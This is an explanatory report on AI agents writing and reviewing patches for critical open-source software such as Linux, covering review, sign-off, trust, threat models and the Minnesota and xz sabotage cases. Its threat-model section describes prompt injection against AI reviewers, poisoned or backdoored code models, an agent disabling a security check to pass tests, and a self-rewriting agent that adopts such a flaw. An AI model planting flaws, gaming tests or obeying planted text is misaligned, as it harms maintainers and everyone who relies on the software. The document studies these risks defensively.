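# AI agents as contributors to critical open-source software: review, sabotage and trust

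## How changes enter critical open-source software, and what AI agents alter

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use, change and share under a public licence. A small part of it is called critical because most of the world's computing depends on it. This part includes kernels such as Linux, the core program that runs a machine's hardware and controls what every other program may do; libraries that compress or encrypt data; and language runtimes, the programs that execute code written in a given language. When thousands of programs use one encryption library, a flaw in the library can become a flaw in all of them, and many of their owners do not know that their programs use it. Volunteers and company engineers maintain the code in public and accept changes from people they have never met. AI systems now write some of those changes and some of the reviews.

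In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a language that runs about three-quarters of the web, gave an idea of how many machines a weakness in open-source software can reach. Tredger (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* that the flaws could let an attacker run code on a vulnerable server without logging in, and that the exposed software included sites built on WordPress and Drupal. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Critical security issue affecting PHP*, told organisations to prepare to update at once. A deliberately planted weakness would reach as many machines by the same route.

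### The path of a Linux patch

Linux is a good example of how changes enter critical open-source software because its developers have written the procedure down. The project also takes in more changes than any one person could read. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers in that release, 333 of them first-time contributors. Two releases later, Igalia's *Linux 7.1 Released* (2026) reported more than 15,000 changes.

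Suppose an engineer at a chip company wants a wireless driver, the code that operates one kind of wireless hardware, to support a new power-saving mode. She writes the change as a patch, which in Linux means a proposed change sent by email. *Submitting patches*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, requires a patch to make one logical change, explain in plain English the problem and its effect on users, and leave the kernel able to build and run. She runs a style checker on the patch and a script that looks up who is responsible for the files she changed. Nobody else has checked her work at this point. She takes responsibility for the patch by adding a line with her name, called the sign-off.

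She then emails the patch to those people and to the mailing list for that part of the kernel. She puts it in the body of the message as plain text so that readers can quote a line and object to it. Reviewers read and question the change before anyone accepts it, a process called code review. They ask whether the problem is real, whether the approach suits the rest of the kernel and whether the code does what the description claims. She has to respond to their comments, and usually sends one or more revised versions.

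A satisfied reviewer can offer a Reviewed-by line, which has a fixed meaning. By offering it, the reviewer states that they have examined the patch, raised any concerns with the author, accepted the answers, and know of no issue that should keep the patch out. They do not guarantee that the code will work.

The patch then goes to a maintainer, a person with authority to accept changes into a project or one part of it. The kernel is divided into subsystems, such as networking and memory management, and most have a designated maintainer who keeps a separate copy of the source, called a tree. The wireless maintainer judges whether the subsystem should take on the code. If he accepts the patch, he adds his own sign-off and becomes responsible for it along with the author. The patch also goes into linux-next, a preview of the coming kernel that changes daily, where testers find out whether it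 conflicts with other people's work. From the wireless tree it moves to the networking tree, whose maintainer mostly relies on the wireless maintainer's judgement. The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* calls this arrangement the "chain of trust" and says it usually has no more than two or three links.

Only Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, can merge changes into the mainline, the official version of the kernel. About every two or three months, he opens a merge window of roughly two weeks, when maintainers ask him to pull in the patches they have collected, at a rate of close to 1,000 a day. He examines some patches closely, but he mainly checks the maintainers and trusts them not to send him bad ones. For version 2.6.38, released in 2011, he personally chose 112 of more than 9,500 patches, a little over 1%, and relied on subsystem maintainers for the rest.

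After the window closes, Torvalds publishes a test version about once a week for six to ten weeks and accepts little except fixes. The main check in this period comes from people who run the test kernels and report what no longer works. Developers often remove a patch that breaks something, but most releases still go out with a handful of known faults of this kind. A separate stable team then issues corrections. Most Linux machines run a vendor's version of the kernel, into which the vendor has copied selected patches, rather than the mainline or its direct updates. A flaw can therefore remain in a vendor's version after the official fix, until the vendor adopts it. The engineer is supposed to remain responsible for her code for as long as people use it.

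Most open-source projects use a shorter process than Linux does. On a site such as GitHub, a contributor opens a pull request, a page that shows the proposed change next to the existing code. Automated tests run, people comment, and a maintainer accepts the change. (Kernel developers use the term differently. *Linux Kernel Maintainer Statistics* explains that their pull requests carry the work of entire subsystems, never one person's contribution.) Reviewers ask the same questions in both systems, but a GitHub pull request takes less preparation from the contributor, and in a small project the maintainer who accepts it may be the only one who reads the code. Linux has more layers of maintainers, but the upper layers do not each review the code again. In the LWN discussion of those maintainer statistics, the developer bfields (2018) took pulls to be "exactly for the case where you're delegating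 review to someone else."

### What the sign-off certifies

The sign-off is a line reading "Signed-off-by", with a name and an email address. Kernel developers introduced it, together with the text behind it, the Developer Certificate of Origin, in 2004. By adding the line a person certifies one of three things about the patch:

- They wrote it, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the open-source licence that the file carries.
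- They based it on earlier work which, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence, and that licence gives them the right to submit the modified version.
- Someone who certified one of these things gave it to them, and they have not modified it.

They also accept that the record, including their name, stays public indefinitely. Linux takes no anonymous contributions. Everyone who passes the patch along adds their own sign-off, so the finished list shows the patch's route from its author to Torvalds.

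The certificate covers the right to submit code, not whether the code is correct or harmless or whether the signer understands it. This hardly mattered when people wrote their own patches, because they usually understood the code at least well enough to write it. With AI, people can submit code they don't understand, and the kernel developers have responded by attaching further duties to the sign-off. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a sign-off, because only a human can legally certify the certificate. The human who signs must review all the AI-generated code, check the licensing and take full responsibility for the contribution. A maintainer cannot tell from the sign-off alone whether that person really did the review.

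### Why projects judge the contributor as well as the code

It matters who sends a patch because review is uneven and doesn't catch every fault. In the Linux 6.19 release, Corbet found a Reviewed-by line on 56% of patches and a Tested-by line on 10%, both slightly above the usual shares. The 56% understates how many patches had a second reader, because a maintainer who applies a patch directly has normally read it but doesn't add that tag. But a reviewer can also add a tag without reading the patch carefully. In *Encouraging more reviewers*, a 2014 kernel mailing-list thread, one participant complained of tags from the patch author's own colleagues and of replies that contained only the tag. He wanted comments and questions as evidence that the reviewer had read and understood the patch.

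The obvious constraint on review is time. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, signed off on 991 patches by other people during the 70 days of the Linux 6.19 cycle, or about fourteen a day. Faults get through, and *A Deeper Look at 125,000 Kernel Vulnerabilities* (Qu, 2026) reports that kernel bugs stay hidden for 2.1 years on average.

So maintainers also consider what they know about the sender, starting with the sender's record. The kernel's networking developers publish such records. *netdev development stats for 7.1* (Kicinski, 2026) describes a score that is roughly the number of other people's patches someone has reviewed minus the number they have posted. It rewards people who review patches as well as posting them. A maintainer who has seen forty sound patches from someone will read the next one differently from a stranger's first, which seems unavoidable with fourteen patches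 a day to get through.

A contributor's stake in the project also matters. Hardware makers contribute a large share of kernel changes (Intel alone supplied 11% of those in 6.19), and a company that sells a chip loses money if its driver fails. Its engineers also sign their changes with names and employers that other developers know, so a bad change can damage their reputations.

Another concern is who will be around when the code breaks. Loris Cro, who works at the foundation behind the Zig programming language, gives the fullest account of this in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026). A maintainer could often write a change with less effort than coaching a newcomer through it. Zig's maintainers coach anyway, betting on the person, because most of a contributor's value to a project comes after the first few changes. In return, they expect contributors to remain responsible for their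 code for some time after it is merged and to help decide what to do when someone finds a fault.

Some evidence suggests that bugs are fixed sooner when their author is still contributing. According to daily.dev's *Who writes the bugs*, a summary of Qu's analysis, kernel authors who fixed their own bugs did so after 0.88 years, while bugs that someone else fixed had lasted 2.59 years. That gap probably exaggerates the effect, since authors tend to notice the easy mistakes while they are still working on the code, and others find the harder ones later. Human contributors don't reliably stay, either. Corbet found that 36% of the 5,424 people whose first kernel patch came during the 5.x series never appeared in another release. Relying on a newcomer to stay was always risky, and maintainers had to judge that risk from whatever evidence a first patch gave them.

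### Four uses of AI

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, writes changes, runs tests and can submit the result with little human help. According to *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (Zhang and Sun, 2026), a contributor can have an agent explore unfamiliar code, alter many files, run the tests, summarise the change and open a plausible pull request in a fraction of the time a human author would need. Discussions of "AI code" often conflate several uses of AI that affect a project in quite different ways.

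Some AI systems suggest the next few lines as a programmer types. The programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion and can still explain the whole patch, so the sign-off means more or less what it meant in 2004.

**Writing a whole patch under supervision.** A person sets the task, the agent does the work, and the person reads the result, signs it and sends it. The kernel rules permit this. An assistant looking for bugs must try to reproduce any non-trivial bug it finds, write and test a fix, state what it could not verify and leave the result with the person. It "must never send anything itself". The value of this supervision depends on how closely the person reads, which can range from line by line to not at all. About 5% of the changes in Linux 7.2 carried the Assisted-by tag, which kernel developers asked contributors to use to disclose AI help, according to a count by the news site LWN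 reported in OMG! Ubuntu (2026). The tag did not show how closely a person had read the change.

**Submitting unattended** means that the agent picks the task, writes the change, sends it and perhaps answers the reviewers, and no person reads any of it first. The kernel rules forbid this, but a maintainer may be unable to tell from an email or a pull request whether anyone supervised the work. If something goes wrong later, the maintainer may have no one to ask, because no one may ever have understood the code.

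**Reviewing.** An AI reviewer reads other people's patches and reports problems. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026) recounts a dispute over Sashiko, an AI system that reviews kernel patches. Andrew Morton, a senior maintainer, wanted to make it mandatory for memory-management work and pointed to a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes replied that the figure counts reviews rather than individual comments, so the share of false comments is higher than it suggests. AI review also creates work. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026) reported that Torvalds attributed to it many of the fixes that swelled the test versions of Linux 7.2. An AI reviewer does not put code into the kernel, but it can still do harm if maintainers come to treat a lack of reported problems as approval.

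### The trust problem

A stranger's first patch used to be a sign of effort, because a person had to spend days learning the project to send one that applied cleanly, followed the conventions and came with a sensible explanation. Ashley Wolf, in GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, describes this effort as a filter and says that most people who got through it had engaged with the project, though it did not guarantee quality. Mitchell Hashimoto built Vouch, a system for recording which contributors a project trusts. He writes in its description, hosted at Ecosyste.ms, that the effort was enough of a filter for his projects for over twenty years, until AI tools made plausible-looking contributions trivial to produce.

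AI tools can make a good patch weaker evidence that its sender is competent. When a maintainer sees a well-made, well-explained patch, the odds that the sender is competent should be multiplied by the rate at which competent people produce such patches, divided by the rate at which incompetent people do. With invented rates of 90% and 10%, the patch multiplies the odds by nine. If AI tools raise the second rate to 80%, it multiplies them by only about 1.1, and the maintainer learns almost nothing about the sender, even if the patch is good. The effort behind a patch was weaker evidence of good faith than of competence, since a patient saboteur could always spend days on one, but it did deter careless and opportunistic people.

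Questioning a patch's author used to be a second test, because someone who did not understand the patch had trouble defending it. Cro describes contributors to Zig who denied using AI, then passed reviewers' questions to a language model and pasted back its answers. The maintainers caught them because the answers were full of mistakes. A better model would make fewer mistakes, so contributors who relied on it would be harder to catch.

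Saffron (2025), a maintainer of the forum software Discourse, writes in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome* that a change can take seconds to create with AI and many hours to review. Apparent effort and fluent explanation used to be evidence of a contributor's competence and, to a lesser degree, good faith. They are weaker grounds for trust now that AI can produce them easily, and finding out whether a change is sound still takes an expert's time.

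One objection is that the old filter was never much good. Wolf concedes that it kept people out, and that maintainers were dealing with floods of machine-made reports from automated scanners long before generative AI. A more serious objection is that AI could also make checking easier. *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, a post by ezyang, a developer with long experience of outside contributions to the machine-learning library PyTorch, recommends that maintainers take over a promising but flawed pull request and have their own agent finish it. Strangers would get one chance at a maintainer's attention, then have to offer "some more costly signal" that they are worth the time. Even so, the aim is a process limited only by human review time, which would still be in short supply.

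The kernel's rules for AI-found bugs try to shift some of the work back to the sender by asking for a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault. A maintainer can check a reproducer quickly and without trusting anyone. If it crashes the unpatched kernel but not the patched one, the bug was real and the patch stops that crash. Somebody still has to read the patch to see whether it also does something else.

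## Threat models: ways a harmful change could enter through an AI author or reviewer

When a patch does something besides what its description claims, the cause may be a mistake or a plan, and the plan may not be the sender's. A harmful change that passes through an AI author or reviewer can come from five sources:

- nobody, when the model makes an honest error
- a person who uses agents to do harm
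- an outsider who plants text that someone else's agent reads
- someone who has tampered with the model or its training data
- the model itself

The code can look the same in all five cases, but they are worth separating because each of the usual safeguards works against some of these sources and hardly at all against others. Those safeguards are review, testing, knowing who sent the change, sign-off, and reverting (undoing) the change.

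### Honest error

An agent's unintentional error does harm if the person supervising the agent, the reviewers and the tests all miss it. Human errors get into software the same way, and projects designed most of their safeguards for human mistakes.

Testing works best when someone other than the code's author decides what to test. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that writes a function to split a list into pages, misses a boundary case, and then writes tests that miss it too. The tests pass, and a reviewer who has only the code and the tests sees no sign of a gap. A contributor's sign-off gives them a reason to read the code and gives maintainers someone to ask about it. Reverting a change limits the damage once somebody notices the fault, but it can't undo a break-in, and vendors' copies of the kernel stay vulnerable until the vendors fix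 them.

The rate at which reviewers catch accidental bugs is a poor guide to how many deliberate flaws they would catch, because a saboteur may choose a kind of flaw that reviewers tend to miss.

### A person using agents

A saboteur needs a patch that hides a weakness, and either a reviewer who misses it or enough standing in the project to avoid close review. Agents can help write the patch. They can also help build standing by writing small, useful fixes, replying to reviewers and commenting on other people's work. One person could use them to run several accounts that look like separate contributors.

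SLSA, a public framework for protecting software from source code to release, lists the case of one actor who uses several accounts to approve their own change. An early version recommended requiring approval from two different trusted persons and having the project track which accounts belong to whom. This stops people from approving their own work under another name, but it doesn't stop sabotage by a trusted person, as happened with the compression library xz. A draft of SLSA says that code review can deal with bad changes from ordinary contributors "at least in theory", but is probably ineffective when the software's producer is the threat.

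Tests are unlikely to catch a backdoor, because it normally doesn't break anything they check. The sign-off does little to prevent sabotage, since someone willing to plant a backdoor will also sign a false certificate, but it can later help investigators find other changes submitted under the same name.

### Planted text

Prompt injection means planting text where an AI system will read it, to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. Security researchers call it indirect when the attacker has no direct access to the system. David C's post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's AI to approve it. In an open-source project, the text could be in a bug report, a code comment or a web page that the agent reads.

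Prompt injection works only if the agent reads material that strangers can write, follows an instruction planted in it, and can do damage as a result. The agent may do the damage through its own permissions, or a person may sign what it wrote.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which attackers type commands into database fields meant for data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Blocking known phrases doesn't solve the problem, since attackers can reword them.

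Knowing who the contributor is doesn't help against planted text, because the contributor may be honest and well known, the sign-off may be true, and the attacker may never have contacted the project. Limiting the agent's permissions helps more. David C recommends that a model have only the privileges of the party whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an agent that sorts strangers' bug reports could not change the code.

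The rule works less well for an AI reviewer, whose job is to read strangers' patches. Even with no permissions, it could follow a planted instruction to report no problems. If maintainers treat a clean report as approval, the reviewer has some power over what gets merged.

### Tampered models

Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data to change how the model behaves. According to NIST (2025), the American standards institute, an attacker may need to control only a relatively small part of the data, and one possible result is a code model that deliberately suggests insecure code. Attackers can also tamper with a finished model and offer it to others. Schneier on Security's *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025) quotes a developer who spent a weekend training an open model, BadSeek, to put backdoors into some of the code it wrote.

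Hidden behaviour can affect a critical project only if it survives any further training, contributors use the model on relevant code, and the resulting flaw gets past review. Further training may not remove the behaviour. NIST cites research in which it persisted both after users trained the model further for their own purposes and after extra safety training.

Before a model reaches contributors, its developer can check downloaded training data against a digital fingerprint, if the data's publisher has provided one. This check can detect data swapped after publication but not data poisoned beforehand, and poisoned samples are hard to find in a very large collection. NIST therefore also advises treating models as untrusted components. For a maintainer, this would mean reading AI-written code as if it came from a stranger, even when a trusted colleague sends it.

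*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) points out that years can pass between poisoning a model and exploiting it. If someone discovered the tampering late, maintainers would want to recheck every patch the model had helped to write, and perhaps revert some. They could do this only if someone had recorded which patches it had helped with.

### The model itself

A model could also write harmful changes, or let them through as a reviewer, without any person wanting it to. Saying that a model "intends" harm is shorthand for saying that its training gave it a tendency to work towards something that neither its developers nor its user asked for.

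This tendency could put a backdoor into a project only if the model's developer failed to catch the tendency in testing, and the model then recognised an opportunity and wrote a flaw that reviewers missed. The backdoor would be no use to the model unless a copy of the model, or another system, could find and use it later. Plain sabotage, such as making a security check slightly less reliable, doesn't need that last step.

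The line between sabotage and honest error is blurred. An agent rewarded in training for passing tests may disable a security check to make them pass, without any hostile aim.

A good track record is weaker evidence of trustworthiness for an agent than for a person. The company behind the agent may replace the underlying model overnight without changing the product name, so the record may describe a model that no longer writes the code. Human sign-off makes someone accountable, but that person may not know about the flaw, and the threat of blame deters people rather than models. The remaining safeguards are human review, limits on what the agent can do, and monitoring by a second AI system. NIST cautions that monitoring systems may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor.

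### Thompson's compiler

People worried about tampered programming tools long before AI could write code. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the lecture he gave on receiving the Turing Award, described a backdoor that nobody could find by reading source code. He put it in a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. It took three steps:

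1. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password known to him that would let him in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this.
2. He added a second change that recognised the compiler's own source. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they use the old version to build the new one. The altered compiler would put both changes into any new compiler it built, even from clean source.
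3. He compiled this version, installed it, and deleted both changes from the source. The source was now clean, and every compiler built from it would still carry the backdoor.

Thompson first gave a harmless example of the same thing. A programmer who wants the compiler to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab first has to tell it that the symbol stands for character number 11. Once that version is installed, the programmer can delete the number from the source, because each compiler builds it into the next. His moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." In the lecture's subtitle, he suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software might matter more, which is close to what open-source maintainers have always done.

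Thompson's point about inspecting tools applies well to AI models. Reading a model's training program reveals even less about its behaviour than reading the compiler's source did in his example, because most of the behaviour comes from the data. A lecture at the University of Cambridge (2026) describes this as a change from "auditable source" to "opaque training data".

But a coding model produces source code, which people can read. Thompson's backdoor existed only in the compiled program, so source review was useless against it, whereas a reviewer can find a tampered model's flaw in the patch. A coding model therefore becomes more like Thompson's compiler as people read less of its output, which happens when projects hand review to AI systems as well.

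Thompson's backdoor also passed itself on, which most coding models have no equally direct way to do. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) looked for something similar in three experimental agents that repeatedly test themselves on practice tasks and then rewrite their own tools and instructions. They supplied tasks that an agent could pass only by switching off a security check on web connections. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, then wrote itself instructions that often led it to switch off the check in later tasks that involved fetching web addresses, though those tasks did not require it. Another adopted the flaw only after the researchers changed an internal prompt that had steered it towards general improvements. The flaw often persisted through further rounds of self-improvement on clean tasks.

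The attack is possible, but much less dependable than Thompson's, which worked every time. The attack also needed an agent that rewrites itself. Commercial agents do a slower version of this. Roesner and Kohno note that Claude Code has substantially written its own later versions, though people review the changes.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

If no single model deserves full trust, one obvious remedy is to have other models check its work. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) proposes this for code generation and compares a set of diverse models to an immune system. How well this works depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

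Suppose, for illustration, that two reviewers each miss 40% of planted flaws. If their errors are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the flaws get past both. If they miss exactly the same flaws, the second reviewer adds nothing and 40% get through. In general, when each reviewer misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that gets past both is *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*). In this example, a correlation of 0.5 would let 28% through.

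In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models reviewed thirty pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors among them. One review by Opus in a fresh session found 56 errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, compared with 64 for two Opus reviews. The different model therefore helped, but independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have found about 96. Some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. The exact numbers are uncertain because an automatic matcher scored the reviews and nobody checked its results by hand.

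Models that write code also tend to fail on the same problems. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems, then combined several solutions to each problem by majority vote. Voting achieved a little over 40% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and under 30% when all the solutions came from one model.

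When one model both writes and reviews a change, its average miss rate as a reviewer may understate how many flaws it will miss. A model that misunderstands a rule can write code that breaks the rule and then, as reviewer, find nothing wrong. A reviewer that misses 40% of flaws in general might miss 70% of those its own model tends to write (these figures are also invented).

Zietsman planted errors of this kind in short functions, each of which broke a rule from a specialised field, and gave them to four AI reviewers without stating the rule. In one function, the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft were swapped. Claude gave the swapped figures as the correct rule in all five attempts, while Gemini noticed the mistake every time. All four reviewers missed a medical coding error in every attempt. Tests based on the written rules caught every error, though Zietsman wrote those tests knowing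 where the errors were. The experiment was tiny, but it suggests that a different model and an outside statement of what the code should do are separate protections. A second model may know a rule that the first got wrong, but if neither knows it, the rule has to come from the specification or hardware manual.

Another risk arises when many projects depend on a few models. Suppose a hundred projects each receive the same kind of flaw, and each has a reviewer that misses 40% of flaws. If the reviewers are independent, about forty projects let the flaw in. If all hundred use the same reviewer and it gives the same answer each time, there is a 60% chance that none let it in and a 40% chance that all do. The average is forty either way, but sharing a reviewer makes the worst outcome much more likely. An attacker who knows what the shared reviewer misses can choose a flaw that gets into all hundred.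 One advantage of sharing a model is that its developer can correct the weakness for every project at once.

Using models from different companies may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one multiple-choice leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when their companies and designs differed. This is a reason to doubt that the problem will fade as models improve, although code review isn't a multiple-choice test.

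### Whether people already pose these threats

None of the five threats is entirely new. People make honest errors, and saboteurs have always been able to join projects. A con artist can mislead a maintainer much as planted text misleads an agent, an attacker can tamper with an ordinary programming tool, and an employee can turn against an employer. Rules about AI also seem pointless against saboteurs, who will ignore them.

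The point about rules applies to only one of the five sources, the person who uses agents to do harm. In the other cases, the contributor may be honest and willing to read every line, restrict an agent's permissions or record which model helped. Rules that require these steps can reduce the danger from planted text or a tampered model even if every saboteur breaks them.

AI may make the old threats worse by allowing more attempts, though this argument is more convincing for honest errors than for sabotage. As an invented example, if each attempt to slip in a flaw had an independent 1% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 10% of the time, and two hundred attempts about 87% of the time. Assuming independence favors the attacker, because maintainers who catch one malicious patch will look harder at the next and may shut out newcomers altogether. A backdoor in a kernel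 also takes skill and, often, a long period of earning trust, and volume can't easily replace either. Careless contributors don't arouse the same suspicion, and every extra patch they submit uses up some review time.

AI also makes credible contributor identities easier to create. One person used to need months or years to build a record of useful patches and sensible replies, but agents could build several such records at once. A well-funded saboteur could always pay people to do this, however, and a project can still ask who is behind an account. Meeting contributors or confirming their employers works as well as before, though it is slow and excludes some honest people.

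The evidence is also mixed on whether shared models set AI agents apart from human contributors, though this looks like the clearest difference between them. In the 1980s, for *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program without discussing it with one another. In a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 tests, compared with an expected 115, and the researchers traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting among three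 programs still cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds.

People therefore have common blind spots too, and these experiments don't establish that AI models have more of them. A better reason for concern is that an attacker can run the same AI reviewer a project uses and find out in private what it misses, which nobody can do with a human maintainer. A project could keep its choice of model and its review instructions secret, or change them often, but secrecy doesn't suit software developed in public.

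## Sabotage by people: the Minnesota study and the xz backdoor

Two well-documented cases show how well review and reputation have protected projects from people who submitted harmful code on purpose. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent flawed patches to Linux as an experiment. In February 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan released a backdoored version of the xz compression library after spending more than two years earning its maintainer's trust. No one has reported that AI played a part in either case.

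### The Minnesota experiment

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu wanted to know whether a contributor could slip a security flaw into an open-source project inside a small, useful-looking fix. They called such a patch a "hypocrite commit" (a commit is a change recorded in a project's history). As Wu and Lu (2020) explained in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, some code needs only one more condition to become dangerous. For example, a program may release a piece of memory but keep its address, which does no harm until later code uses that address. A patch for another minor bug can supply the missing condition. The reviewer sees a plausible fix for a real bug, and part of the danger is in code the patch doesn't touch.

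Wu and Lu first studied 138 old patches that had introduced bugs, to find out why reviewers had missed them. For the live test, they used an analysis program to find three of these nearly dangerous places in Linux, along with three real minor bugs. For each bug, they wrote a flawed fix of under five lines and a correct one. They emailed the flawed fixes to kernel developers under false identities. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers would immediately point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and provide the correct one. They reported that in all three cases the maintainers confirmed they would not go ahead with the flawed patch.

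IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that had accepted the resulting paper, later investigated and found that the researchers had sent five patches from two anonymous Gmail addresses. One had nothing to do with the study, and they had sent it from the wrong account by accident. Another was valid, and Linux maintainers accepted it. According to an LWN article quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, the researchers had meant it to contain a bug but got the bug wrong. The other three contained bugs, and maintainers accepted none of them, though not always because they had spotted the bug.

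Review kept out every flawed patch, but this is only partly reassuring. A maintainer who turns down a patch for a reason unrelated to the flaw may well accept a revised version that still contains it. Jones, who writes about software engineering research, also pointed out that three patches are far too few to estimate how often reviewers miss such flaws. Even if reviewers normally accepted half of all patches like these, they would turn down three in a row one time in eight. The conference committee called the paper's description of the patches ambiguous and in some cases misleading, and concluded that the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims.

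The identity check did worse. Linux accepted a patch from an invented person despite its rule against anonymous contributions. The patch happened to be harmless.

### Consent and the ban

When Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter in November 2020, several people objected that the maintainers had never agreed to take part. A group of security researchers made the same complaint to the conference chairs in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*. Wu and Lu answered that they had studied a process rather than individuals, and apologised for wasting maintainers' time. They had not consulted their university's ethics board before the experiment. When they later did, the board decided that the work was not human-subjects research. The conference kept the paper, which its reviewers had rated in the top 5% of submissions.

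The committee changed its mind the following spring. It found that the ethics board had received too little detail about the experiment. Its members still disagreed about whether the maintainers counted as human subjects, but they had no doubt that the study had violated people's autonomy. They also thought a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been equally good science with much less risk of harm.

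Some readers of the case probably wouldn't accept that last point, because people who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully than usual.

Companies that test their staff with fake scam emails avoid this problem by having a senior manager approve the test without warning everyone else. Wu and Lu (2021) came to a similar view in their withdrawal letter of 26 April 2021, writing that they should have asked community leaders to approve the goals and methods beforehand. They withdrew the paper to avoid benefiting from an improperly conducted study and to keep others from taking it as a model. The committee had been about to vote on retracting it.

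In April 2021 another developer at the university posted a buggy patch based on the output of an experimental analysis tool, and kernel developers suspected that the experiment was still going on. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, banned the entire university from contributing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. The new patch turned out to be an honest mistake. The ban was a poor defence against patches like the earlier test ones, which had come from Gmail accounts, and it mostly affected people who contributed openly under the university's name.

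### What the re-review found

Kroah-Hartman also proposed reverting 190 of the university's earlier patches. Other developers checked them, found most acceptable and dropped those from the proposal. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, then organised a review of all 435 changes associated with the university. Reviewers found that 349 were correct and 39 needed fixing. Later patches had already fixed another 25. Of the remaining 22, one was removed at its author's request, and the others either no longer mattered or predated the research group.

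About 15% of the changes (the 39 and the 25 together) had therefore been faulty, but the faults were not sabotage. Cook (2021), replying in the mailing-list thread *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, distinguished the deliberate flaws in the 2020 test patches from the unintentional ones found in the re-review. The 39 outstanding faults are better evidence of the limits of ordinary review than the three test patches, because maintainers had accepted them. They don't show that the university's work was worse than average, since nobody gave 435 changes from other contributors the same scrutiny.

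A commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the board thanked 85 developers for checking the patches. The developers could search for the patches by name and email address, but this missed some. Lu told Cook about a visiting student who had sent four patches from a Gmail address, none of which Linux had accepted. A similar search would not find patches written with a tampered AI model, because those could come from anyone. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now ask researchers to say how they found a problem and which analysis programs or other tools they used.

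### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

The Minnesota researchers sent their patches to maintainers who did not know them. Jia Tan was also unknown to the xz project at first, but attacked only after becoming a trusted contributor.

Lasse Collin had designed the xz file format with others' help in the 2000s and still maintained the software, unpaid, in his spare time. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public emails and code records. Tan's first patch, in October 2021, added a small configuration file for text editors. More patches followed, and they seem fine even in retrospect.

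In April 2022, someone calling himself Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that Tan's patches were taking too long to be merged, although Collin had already accepted four of them. A second correspondent, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow and said that his own resources were too limited, so Tan might have a bigger role in future. Kumar then wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited his ability to care for the software, and reminded the list that "this is an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work.

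By the end of June, Collin was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer. Many of the email addresses behind the complaints never appeared anywhere else on the internet, and *Timeline of the xz open source attack* concludes that they were probably fakes created to make Collin give Tan more control. Collin had no obvious way to know this, because the complaints looked like those that users of neglected projects send, and Tan had been doing good work for months.

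By December 2022, fourteen months after the first patch, Tan was merging changes directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a release for the first time. That month Tan also changed the settings of a Google testing service to receive its bug reports for xz. This was a normal change for a new maintainer to make, but it meant that an attacker would be among the first to hear if automated tests found something odd.

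### The release and its discovery

Tan put the backdoor into version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024. On some Linux systems, it would have let the attacker run any command without logging in, through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. Tan hid most of it among test files that nobody was likely to read closely and put another part only in the packaged release, so someone who read only the public source code would not have seen all of it.

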